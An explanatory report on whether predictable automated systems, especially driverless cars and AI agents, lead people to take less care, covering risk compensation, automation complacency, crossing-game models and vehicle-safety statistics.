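# Does Predictable AI Behavior Make People Less Careful?

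## What predictability is and how it could make people less careful

People who share a road or a workplace with a machine adjust their behavior to what they expect it to do. Engineers generally try to make machines predictable because people can avoid a hazard they see coming. But people who expect a machine to behave well may also take less care around it. Road safety researchers have studied this effect since the 1930s, and aviation and computing researchers later took it up.

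Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross a street with no traffic light as a driverless car approaches, and the car's software brakes for anyone in its path. The first time, the pedestrian waits until the car has visibly slowed. After some weeks in which every such car has stopped, the pedestrian looks only briefly before stepping out. Or suppose a control room operator supervises an automated system while also answering calls and writing up a log. In the first week, the operator compares each output with the raw readings. After months without an error, the operator glances at the system a few times an hour and may not notice the next failure for a while.

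Both people have learned something true about the machine. Whether the new habit leaves anyone worse off depends on how much safer the machine is than what it replaced and how much less careful the person has become.

### Predictability, reliability and caution

Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in a given situation, whether or not that behavior is safe or correct. Reliability is the share of cases in which the system does its task correctly. A kitchen scale that always reads fifty grams too high is wrong every time but perfectly predictable, and a cook who knows the error can subtract it. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates the two terms because failures can be predictable.

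*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that two AI agents (software that carries out tasks of many steps on its own) can have the same accuracy score even if one fails on specific, foreseeable tasks and the other fails at random. A supervisor who knows that an agent often gets date formats wrong can check the dates and skip the rest, but if the failures are random, the supervisor can't tell in advance what to check. The paper treats predictability as one part of a broader "reliability" and measures it by whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. This report's usage is closer to that of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate the indicators of whether a system's output is valid.

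High reliability makes a system partly predictable. If a system is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, people who predict that it will be right will almost always be correct, but they can't tell from this which case will be the exception. The operator in the control room is in this position.

A system can be cautious, meaning that it tends to choose the safer action, and still be hard to read. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a turning vehicle, nine of them involving automated vehicles. Those vehicles kept a smooth, steady speed, and some pedestrians slowed down anyway, perhaps because they saw no braking to signal that the car would yield. Human drivers often slowed earlier, which gave pedestrians a clearer cue.

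People respond to how predictable a system seems to them. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) built a questionnaire to measure this perception and tested it on 200 people working with a program that classified the sentiment of texts. When the researchers made the program more random, participants predicted its outputs less accurately but did not feel that it had become less predictable. Explaining the outputs changed how predictable the program felt, but not how accurately participants predicted them. People can therefore relax because they wrongly believe they can predict what a system will do. Conversely, they may not become less careful after an improvement they don't notice. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) reviewed how road users reacted to safety changes and found no case in which a change invisible to them had produced a measurable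 response.

### Three routes to less care

Risk compensation is taking more risk, or less care, because one feels better protected. In a lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund described it as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. It mostly concerns the user, the person whom the safety measure protects. Evans describes a 1976 experiment in which drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming one, while the experimenter switched their car between normal and restricted acceleration. Normal acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the physical safety margin, but drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the gain.

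Economists call risk compensation the Peltzman effect when it cancels a noticeable part of a measure's benefit. The name comes from Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had offset virtually all the benefit of American vehicle safety rules. The separate hypothesis that people aim for a fixed amount of danger is called risk homeostasis, and neither term implies it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes compensation as a pattern in observable behavior and homeostasis as a proposed psychological mechanism that restores a preferred level of perceived risk. Evans rejected the claim that drivers restore the old level of risk, because most of the responses in the review fell short of a full offset or went beyond one.

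Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, and so missing failures or catching them late. The complacent person is the supervisor, whose job is to catch errors and who may be in no personal danger. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. So the operator's phone calls and log are part of the cause. An early laboratory experiment had found that people were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant, but only if they had several tasks to do.

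Exploitation is knowingly using a system's foreseeable response to gain an advantage. Bystanders can do this even though they neither own nor supervise the system. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, write that people quickly learn they can push in front of a robot that stops for every obstacle. Adam Millard-Ball reached a similar conclusion with a game-theoretic model of crosswalks. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary, pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around cars that avoid risk by design.

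Exploiting a predictable car isn't necessarily very dangerous. If the car always stops, a pedestrian who steps out saves a few seconds and delays the passengers by about as much. The danger comes from being wrong about the car or its backup. In Soni and Fox's own experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a slow automated vehicle, and a human operator on board, who could cut the power, had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved were exploiting this backup, which they correctly understood was there. They said afterwards that they had deliberately been testing the operator and would have behaved less aggressively without this safeguard.

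More than one of these routes can apply to the same person. A driver supervising a self-steering car is both protected by the system and responsible for it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that people who use AI agents also have two roles, because they pursue their own goal through the agent and must approve its actions. They add that after many approval requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

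### When less care is reasonable

Checking an AI's outputs takes time and attention, so it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose that checking one output takes a minute and always reveals an error, and that a missed error takes 200 minutes to repair. If one output in 100 is wrong, a check saves two minutes of repair on average, so it is worth making. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it saves only 12 seconds, and a sensible person stops checking. But if a missed error took 5,000 minutes to repair, a check would save five minutes on average even at this lower failure rate, and the person should keep checking.

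People do seem to reason roughly like this. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. These users checked more when the stakes were high and less when time was short or the system had a good record. One described examining the system's work at first and later deciding to let it get on with the job. But some had stopped checking without noticing, and found out only when something visibly went wrong.

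For this reason a missed error is poor evidence of complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that inferring complacency only from errors is somewhat circular, because it defines the cause by its assumed result. They also accept that shifting attention away from a highly reliable aid may be rational. They report an alternative method, which compares how often a person checks with how often it would have been best to check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did this for a simulated flight task by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. People working with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty than the model's optimum. The best checking rate in that model did not depend on the automation's reliability. This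 is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation in minutes above, and it shows how much the best rate depends on the penalties assumed.

Giving up checks can be reasonable for the supervisor and still harm someone else. In the example with the 200-minute repair, it lets through one error per 1,000 outputs where none got through before. If the supervisor does the repairs, giving up the checks is still worthwhile, because 200 minutes of repairs replace 1,000 minutes of checking. It may not be worthwhile if the error affects a patient or a passenger.

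Total harm rises when people's care falls by more than the risk does. Painted crosswalks may be an example, though the data are old. Evans cites a 1972 comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crosswalks over five years, in which vehicles struck 177 pedestrians in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but about twice as many were hit there per person crossing. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safer without making drivers careful enough to justify that feeling. The counts fit that explanation but don't prove it, because they don't measure how carefully people crossed.

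### Two worked examples

The offset share is the fraction of a safety measure's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behavior. Evans gives the relation in the form

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change in safety,

where the expected change assumes that everybody behaves as before, and *f* stands for the response of road users. The offset share is −*f*. It is zero if people do not react and 100% if their reaction cancels the whole benefit. Above 100%, the measure has made things worse. It can also be negative, when people respond to a measure by becoming more careful.

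In the pedestrian example, with invented numbers, ordinary cars injure 10 people per million risky crossings, and cars that always stop injure 2, a reduction of 80%. If pedestrians respond by making two million risky crossings instead of one million, 4 people are injured, so injuries fall by 60% instead of the expected 80%. The offset share is the missing 20 percentage points divided by the expected 80, or 25%. Injuries would return to 10 only if risky crossings rose fivefold.

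It takes less carelessness to cancel a smaller safety gain. If the new cars had reduced the risk per crossing by only 10%, an 11% rise in risky crossings would have cancelled the benefit, and a doubling would have increased injuries by 80%. The fivefold margin also holds only around the cars that stop. Suppose one car in ten is of this kind and pedestrians, out of habit, double their risky crossings in front of all cars. Injuries would then rise by 84%, and ordinary cars would cause nearly all of them.

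For the operator, the quantity of interest is the number of failures that nobody catches:

undetected failures = failure rate × miss rate.

Suppose a system fails once in 100 cases and its supervisor misses 20% of the failures. That leaves 2.0 undetected failures per 1,000 cases. If a better version fails once in 1,000 cases, and the supervisor relaxes and misses 80% of the failures, undetected failures still drop to 0.8 per 1,000. But if the supervisor had originally missed only 5%, undetected failures would have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 per 1,000.

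| Original miss rate | Undetected failures per 1,000 cases, old system | New system, miss rate unchanged | New system, 80% missed | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 78% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 167% |

More generally, suppose the failure rate falls from *p* to *p*/*k* and the miss rate rises from *m* to *m′*. The rate of undetected failures goes from *pm* to *pm′*/*k*, so it increases only if *m′* is greater than *km*. Since a miss rate can't exceed 100%, this is possible only if *m* was below 1/*k*. When failures become ten times rarer, for example, complacency can increase undetected failures only if the supervisor used to miss fewer than one failure in ten. If the supervisor used to miss 5% of failures, the miss rate would have to rise above 50%.

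Complacency is thus a net danger mainly where supervision used to be good. A supervisor who was already careless has little vigilance to lose, so almost any gain in reliability outweighs the loss. This rule assumes that all failures are equally serious and that the number of cases stays the same. If an organization hands over five times as many cases because the system is better, the 0.8 undetected failures become 4.0 for every 1,000 cases handed over before, twice the original number.

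### What a study has to measure

Studies of this question measure behavior, detection or harm, and each answers a different part of it. Behavior means how often people step into the road, how closely they follow another car, or how often they look at a screen. It is the easiest to record, and a change in it shows that people have responded, but not whether they responded too much. Asking people for their opinions is a weak substitute for observing their behavior. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites research in which pedestrians expected fully automated cars always to stop for them, but real-world observation found no discernible difference in how pedestrians acted around such cars.

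To measure detection, a researcher has to know when the system failed, which often means planting the failures. Recording whether people check the system's work is not enough. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote computer code, and distinguished how attentive participants felt, what they did, and whether they caught the defects. Participants often felt confident and ran checks while missing defects that produced no visible error. A finding that people overlook 80% of failures fits either outcome in the table. Telling the outcomes apart also requires the earlier miss rate and both failure rates.

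Measuring harm, meaning injuries, crashes or errors that reach someone, is the most direct way to answer the question. It is also the hardest, because serious harm is rare and because calculating the offset share requires estimating what would have happened if nobody had changed their behavior. Evans concluded that researchers can determine how people respond to a safety measure only by observing what happens after it is introduced, and usually with great difficulty.

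## What economic and game models predict

Economists and game theorists treat care as a choice. Looking, waiting and driving slowly take time or effort, and people do less of them when they gain less by it. These models can't establish how much of a safety gain is offset by people taking less care, but they show what the size of the offset depends on.

### Peltzman's driver

Peltzman's 1975 paper describes a driver who weighs safety against "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and whatever else a driver can get only by accepting more risk. In Peltzman's model, extra intensity adds less risk in a safer car, so the driver chooses more of it. An engineer who estimates the safer car's benefit leaves out this change by assuming that people will drive it as they drove the old one.

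LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, calculates how a driver would respond to a safer car. The intensity a driver can enjoy is the car's safety level *S* times the accident risk the driver accepts, and the driver's satisfaction is intensity × (1 − risk). With *S* = 1, the best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs legible.) If the car became twice as safe and the driver kept the same intensity, the risk would fall to 25%. But the driver does best by doubling the intensity to 1.0, which leaves the risk at 50% and cancels the whole safety gain, an offset share of 100%.

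Two effects cancel out here. Each increase in intensity adds less risk than before, which is a reason to take more of both. The driver is also better off overall, and can give up some of the gain to be safer. These effects cancel exactly only because of the formula for satisfaction. As a function of risk, satisfaction is *S* × risk × (1 − risk), so a larger *S* raises the whole curve without moving its peak.

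A driver with different preferences keeps part of the safety gain. Suppose the driver wants to minimize travel time plus the expected cost of crashes. Travel time is proportional to 1/*v*, where *v* is speed. If crash risk is proportional to *v*/*S*, the total cost is *A*/*v* + *Bv*/*S*, where *A* and *B* are the weights the driver gives to time and crashes. This cost is lowest at *v* = √(*AS*/*B*). When *S* doubles, the driver speeds up by 41%, and the risk falls by 29% instead of 50%. The offset share is therefore 41%, or 59% if the risk grows with the square of speed.

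These drivers consider only the harm to themselves. If *S* stands for a seat belt, the driver who speeds up by 41% is still 29% safer, but pedestrians face 41% more risk. Peltzman considered this shift of harm from car occupants to pedestrians consistent with drivers' best response.

*A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (1977) disputed the idea that better-protected drivers take more risks to have more time to earn money, and concluded that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of driver behavior. This contradicts Peltzman's claim in a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

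### Wilde's target level of risk

Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, proposed that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the population's target level of risk, which is the risk people are willing to accept. If a new road feels less risky than that, they speed up or pay less attention until the risk they perceive matches the target. On this view, a safety measure has no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it lowers the target. To lower it, Wilde recommended incentives that give people more reason to look forward to the future.

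The textbook driver who stays at 50% no matter which car they drive behaves as if there were such a target. This is one of many possible outcomes in Peltzman's framework, but Wilde's theory treats it as the general rule.

Wilde, Robertson and Pless' *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* is a published debate about whether people adjust their behavior to keep their risk constant. The case for the theory drew on countries that had switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Drivers were more cautious at first, and crashes fell until people realized that the danger was smaller than they had thought. This suggests that people take more care when traffic becomes hard to predict, but it is weak evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because a driver who simply weighs risk against time would do the same. The case against the theory was that drivers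 cannot hold their risk constant, because most of them crash too rarely to know what it is.

The bigger difficulty is measuring the target level of risk. In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams called the theory "plausible but untestable" because nobody can measure the target and no single index covers all accident losses. Without a separate measure of the target, a defender of the theory can say that it fell if deaths fall after a new safety rule, or that it stayed the same if they don't. Adams still thought that researchers often underestimate risk compensation. He also distrusted accident counts as a measure of danger, because a road that frightens parents into keeping their children away may have no recorded accidents.

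The theory fails if taken literally, as a claim about actual risk. Evans notes in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that deaths per mile were more than nine times as high on some American rural roads as on urban Interstate highways, and that risk is far higher at intersections than between them. Drivers surely know that intersections are more dangerous, yet they don't take enough extra care to equalize the risk. Evans allows that drivers today might feel as safe as drivers did in 1920, but regards this as a different claim.

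### The crossing game

Pedestrians make a similar trade between time and risk. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) treats a crosswalk encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. In a summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he explains that pedestrians usually give way to human drivers because pedestrians have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither drunk nor distracted, so the pedestrian can go first.

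A simplified version of the game gives an exact threshold. Let *b* be the time saved by crossing at once, *C* the cost of a collision expressed in seconds, and *y* the probability that the car fails to yield. Waiting gains nothing. Crossing gains *b* with probability 1 − *y* and loses *C* with probability *y*, so it pays if

(1 − *y*)*b* − *yC* > 0, which means *y* < *b*/(*b* + *C*).

With *b* = 10 seconds and *C* = 1,000,000 seconds, the threshold failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. If human drivers fail to yield once in 1,000 encounters, a pedestrian who steps out loses 990 seconds on average. If a driverless car fails to yield once in a million, the pedestrian gains 9 seconds on average. If pedestrians know that the car always yields, *C* does not deter them from stepping out, however large it is.

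A million seconds is less than twelve days, so this value of *C* suits minor injuries better than deaths. A pedestrian who could lose thirty years of life should step out only if the failure rate is below about 1 in 100 million. Nobody can confirm a rate that low by watching traffic. Even after seeing 1,000 cars in a row stop, a pedestrian can only rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. People who step out are therefore either trusting the car's design or reading too much into a short run of successes.

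The formula also assumes that a car that doesn't yield always hits the pedestrian, but real pedestrians can watch the car and step back. If watching takes one second's worth of effort and prevents 99 out of 100 collisions, stepping out while watching is worthwhile once *y* is below about 1 in 1,100, and watching remains worthwhile until *y* falls to about 1 in a million. Between those values, a calculating pedestrian exploits the car but still looks, so as *y* falls, exploitation should appear well before carelessness does.

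Millard-Ball predicts that the harm will mostly be delay. In The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), he compares riding in a self-driving car to driving past crowds of unsupervised five-year-olds. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes his three scenarios: pedestrians may take over city centers, governments may hold them back with fences and fines, or people may keep driving themselves because human drivers get through faster.

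One condition on the prediction, which Millard-Ball states explicitly, is that the car must have room to brake. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) gives the stopping distance as *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the car's speed, *t* the reaction time, *μ* the grip of the tires and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and a grip of 0.7, a car needs 21 meters to stop. A pedestrian who takes a second to react and then walks clear of the car's path can escape unaided only if the car is more than about 32 meters away. Camara and Fox call the range between these distances the trust zone, where only the car can prevent a collision. If the car is closer than 21 meters, it will hit the pedestrian even if it is programmed always to yield. At 30 km/h, the trust zone runs from about 9 to 19 meters.

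Pedestrians must also know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caution that they may be unable to tell until such cars are more common. Pedestrians who can't tell face the average failure rate across all cars. If human drivers fail to yield once in 1,000 encounters and automated cars never do, that average drops below the threshold of 1 in 100,000 only when more than 99% of cars are automated. A visible marking on automated cars would immediately remove this reason for pedestrians to be careful around them.

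Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modeled a cyclist who can recognize automated cars. The cyclist always rides out in front of these cars, but only 6% of the time in front of human drivers. In a million simulated encounters, collisions still became rarer as the share of automated cars rose. This result largely follows from the assumption that automated cars always stop. The researchers then gave cars priority and added a modest but certain fine for crossing in front of them. With the fine replacing the fear of being hit as a deterrent, the cyclist waited and the automated car drove on.

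Small children and people absorbed in their phones don't calculate the risk of stepping into the road. They don't take more risk when cars are safer, so they get the full benefit of the added safety. The model leaves out one exception, which is a child who copies adults who have learned to step out in front of safer cars.

### Sequential Chicken

If every pedestrian pushes in front, a car that always yields never gets through a crowd. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Charles Fox and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018 with a model called Sequential Chicken, which Camara and Fox review. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point on a grid and are *y* and *x* squares away from it. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Going slow costs time, but arriving together costs far more. The value of a position, *v*(*y*,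 *x*), is the outcome that the two players can expect if both play as well as possible. It equals the value of a small game whose four results are the possible next positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| **Car fast** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

Both players always move forward, so every sequence ends when they collide or someone gets past. A computer can work backward from the known values at the end.

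A simplified last turn shows why the solution involves chance. Suppose the two players are level. If they choose the same speed, they collide and each lose 100 seconds. If they choose different speeds, the slower one loses one second. Nothing distinguishes the players, so neither can count on the other to give way. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the other player goes fast. The average loss is then 100*p* from going fast and *p* + 100(1 − *p*) from going slow. These losses are equal at *p* = 100/199, so each player goes slow with a probability just under one half.

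The expected loss at this point is about 50 seconds. One turn earlier, staying level means losing 50 seconds instead of 100, and the same calculation applies with the new figure. Eight turns before the last, the probability of yielding is only 7%. As in the full model, both players mostly hold their course at first and become more likely to yield as they get closer. The contest ends once one yields and the other doesn't. Pedestrians followed much the same pattern in Soni and Fox's test with a real, very slow vehicle.

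The car gets through because there is always some chance that it won't yield. This credible threat works even if everyone knows the probabilities, because the pedestrian can't predict what the car will do in a particular encounter. It also means that the car sometimes hits someone. In the simplified game, given enough turns, the probability of a collision settles near the time lost by yielding divided by twice the harm of a collision, with both measured in seconds. If yielding loses one second and a collision is as bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds, that is 1 in 2 million encounters. A fleet with 10 million such encounters a day would hit about five people a day.

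Camara and Fox call deliberate collisions unethical and propose smaller penalties that occur more often. In the model, a penalty's deterrent effect is its size times its probability. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 seconds therefore deters a pedestrian as much as a 50% chance of an unpleasant moment that the pedestrian would give up 20 seconds to avoid, because both have an expected penalty of 10 seconds. A car could create such a moment by briefly entering the pedestrian's personal space. Other options under discussion include sounding the horn and spraying water at people who deliberately block the car.

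The main objection is that a company that programs a car to occasionally hit people has decided in advance that some will be hurt. Camara and Fox note that the law might treat a resulting death as murder rather than manslaughter. They found almost no precedent for engineers deliberately harming members of the public, even to benefit a larger number. They also consider the legal status of the milder penalties unclear, and compare them to Facebook's experiment of showing some users sad news without their consent.

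One argument for letting self-driving cars edge forward, sound their horns and leave pedestrians unsure whether they will stop is that human drivers already do. But on Millard-Ball's account, pedestrians wait for human drivers largely because a driver may be drunk or inattentive, and nobody chose that danger as a way of clearing the road. A carmaker's setting would also apply every time any car in its fleet met a pedestrian. The argument is more convincing as a defense of mild assertiveness, such as creeping forward slowly enough to be able to stop. Pedestrians who know the car will stop may learn to ignore the creeping, though, unless they dislike having a car so close.

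### Moral hazard among human drivers

Human drivers may rely on automated cars to avoid a crash. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because others bear part of the loss. In *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, Hoy and Polborn (2014) model a population in which each person's welfare depends on their own care, everyone else's average care and the quality of safety technology. Better technology can raise or lower care, depending on whether it makes a little extra care more or less worthwhile.

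In this model, devices that soften crashes, such as airbags, always make care less worthwhile, while devices that prevent crashes can make it more or less worthwhile. Better brakes may increase the value of attention, because a driver who spots a hazard can do more about it. A drowsiness alarm partly replaces a rest stop, so it makes stopping less worthwhile. Hoy and Polborn show that an improvement can leave everyone worse off, even if it costs nothing, because one person's carelessness endangers others.

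Automated cars that dodge other people's mistakes resemble the drowsiness alarm. Suppose checking a blind spot takes a driver 1 unit of effort and always prevents a crash. Changing lanes without checking causes a crash once in 1,000 times if the other car has a human driver, and never if it is automated. A crash is as bad for each of the two parties as 2,000 units of effort.

| Share of automated cars | Crashes per 1,000 unchecked lane changes | Value of a check if the driver bears only their own loss | Value of a check if the driver pays for both |
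|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Drivers check as long as the value exceeds 1. If they bear only their own losses, they stop checking once automated cars exceed half of the traffic, and crashes jump from zero to almost 0.5 per 1,000 lane changes. Crashes then decline as the remaining human drivers disappear. Drivers who are liable for both sides' losses keep checking until automated cars reach 75% of traffic. Beyond that point, the burden of checking outweighs the harm it prevents, so it is reasonable to stop.

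A negligence rule has the same effect if courts blame drivers for omitting any precaution that is less burdensome than the expected harm it would prevent. But a court would have to find out whether the driver looked, and Hoy and Polborn assume that the authorities cannot observe this kind of care. Full insurance would weaken the incentive again. Hoy and Polborn cite a model by Muermann and Kunreuther in which partial insurance and assigning losses by fault can lead to better decisions for everyone.

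Liability also changes the crossing game. According to the Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, Volvo and Google promised to accept liability for collisions involving their automated cars, which obliges them to build cars that avoid all contact. That lowers *y* and makes it safer to step out. In Millard-Ball's regulatory scenario, liability falls mainly on pedestrians who break the law, so *C* rises and they have more reason to wait.

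### Where the assumptions are weakest

All these models assume that people know the odds and respond to small differences in expected cost. Most also assume that people place a stable value on time, which Evans doubts is true of drivers. People stroll to their cars, so it seems odd that they would then risk their lives to save seconds. A drunk driver does not speed to get home three minutes earlier. Evans also mentions a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no destination and were driving around to keep cool.

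Evans also argues that a likely small penalty influences drivers more than a remote chance of death, so the prospect of a $20 fine controls speed better than the risk of dying. If pedestrians are similar, they will hardly notice whether a car fails once in 10,000 encounters or once in a million, although the difference matters greatly in the crossing game. They will respond to what they see often, such as cars braking for them. Fines and intrusions into personal space would also deter them more than rare collisions.

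The models' predictions also depend on values that have to be measured separately. In the studies that Camara and Fox review, the collision cost inferred from people's behavior ranged from about 3 seconds in a laboratory walking game to a practically infinite amount in virtual reality. If crossing saves 10 seconds, that range moves the crossing threshold from 77% to almost zero. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) described game models of pedestrians as "still in their infancy" and relevant only in crowded places. Peltzman's model also allows for both a driver who gives up the whole safety gain and one who gives up 41% of it, and only crash data can show which is more typical.

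## Statistics on vehicle safety rules and devices

Crash records alone can't show how much of a safety gain drivers give back by driving less carefully, because nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred if everybody had kept driving as before. Most disputes about the Peltzman effect are about how to estimate that number.

### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman related trends in published death figures to economic and other variables to find out whether the rules had made a difference. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had "not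 affected the highway death rate".

Peltzman thought the safety equipment helped occupants. According to the summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, he concluded that additional deaths among people outside the cars had offset this benefit. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more guarded and calls the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". That implies an offset share above zero, but possibly well below 100%.

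The weak point of this method is the forecast of deaths without the rules. Suppose that 100 people would have died without them, that 80 died with them, and that nobody changed their driving. A researcher who correctly forecasts 100 deaths finds the expected 20% reduction and no offset. One who forecasts 90 finds a reduction of only 11% and concludes that less careful driving cancelled 44% of the expected benefit. One who forecasts 80 finds no reduction and concludes that it cancelled all of the benefit.

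A reanalysis found numerous errors in Peltzman's data, and his model failed to predict death rates even for the years before the rules. Garbacz (1985) estimated the same basic model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*. He found little or no evidence of offsetting and concluded that the rules had substantially reduced deaths.

Many researchers had accepted that the rules failed to save lives. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, write that these researchers "infer" that safer cars lead to more dangerous driving. The researchers had not observed this change in driving directly. When it is inferred from the gap between the lives the rules were forecast to save and the lives they did save, the estimate includes any errors in the forecast as well as any real change in driving.

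### The Munich taxis

In a Munich experiment on anti-lock brakes, Aschenbrenner and Biehl used a comparison group instead of a forecast. These brakes keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* explains that they had done well in tests but were not yet widespread. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, so that careful drivers could not choose the better brakes.

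An analysis of earlier crashes had predicted that anti-lock brakes on every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany. But the crash records of the Munich cabs from 1981 to 1983 showed no overall difference between the two groups, although their types of crashes differed. In 1985 and 1986, the researchers collected data on acceleration, driving behavior and attitudes. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. They concluded that anti-lock brakes would remain ineffective in the long run because less cautious driving cancels their benefit.

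Taken at face value, this is an offset share of about 100%. Random assignment makes the trial better evidence than Peltzman's national trends, but the result could still be due to chance. A trial of this kind needs about 1,400 crashes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. The driving data also came from later years than the crash data, so they can't show directly that careless driving caused the earlier crashes.

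Anti-lock brakes may also have prevented fewer crashes than expected for reasons other than carelessness. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even if they knew how the system worked. One possible explanation is that younger men are physically better able to brake hard enough. A 2004 study found that the brakes reduced crashes between vehicles by 18% but increased the number of vehicles running off the road by 35%. Anti-lock brakes let drivers steer during emergency braking, so drivers could steer off the road without having taken any extra risks beforehand.

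Researchers in Canada, Denmark and Germany observed that drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to drive faster, follow more closely and brake later. Drivers probably compensated for these brakes, but the evidence doesn't show that this explains all of the missing safety benefit.

### Seat-belt laws

American states introduced seat-belt laws at different times, which gave researchers many comparisons. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used these differences in timing to study belt use and traffic deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

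Cohen and Einav tested whether drivers compensate for wearing seat belts by driving less carefully. They looked at deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A seat belt can't protect these people, so it can affect their deaths only by changing how drivers behave. If belted drivers are less careful, more people outside cars should die. They found that belt use significantly reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among non-occupants.

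This test is good at ruling out a complete offset of the kind Peltzman described. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died each year. If belts reduced occupant deaths by 5%, or 1,750 a year, non-occupant deaths would have to rise by 35% to cancel the gain. But if more careless driving cancelled only 10% of the gain, non-occupant deaths would rise by only 3.5%, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The test also misses careless driving that kills only the driver or other people in cars.

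Cohen and Einav also showed that comparing states without adjusting for lasting differences between them can produce a false Peltzman effect. In that comparison, a 1% increase in belt use went with 0.11% more occupant deaths. People may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts appear to cause deaths. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, a 1% increase went with 0.05% fewer deaths. When they used only the changes in belt use that the laws caused, the reduction was 0.13%. They suspect that the same bias led two researchers to accept the compensation theory in the 1990s, including Garbacz, who had rejected it in 1985.

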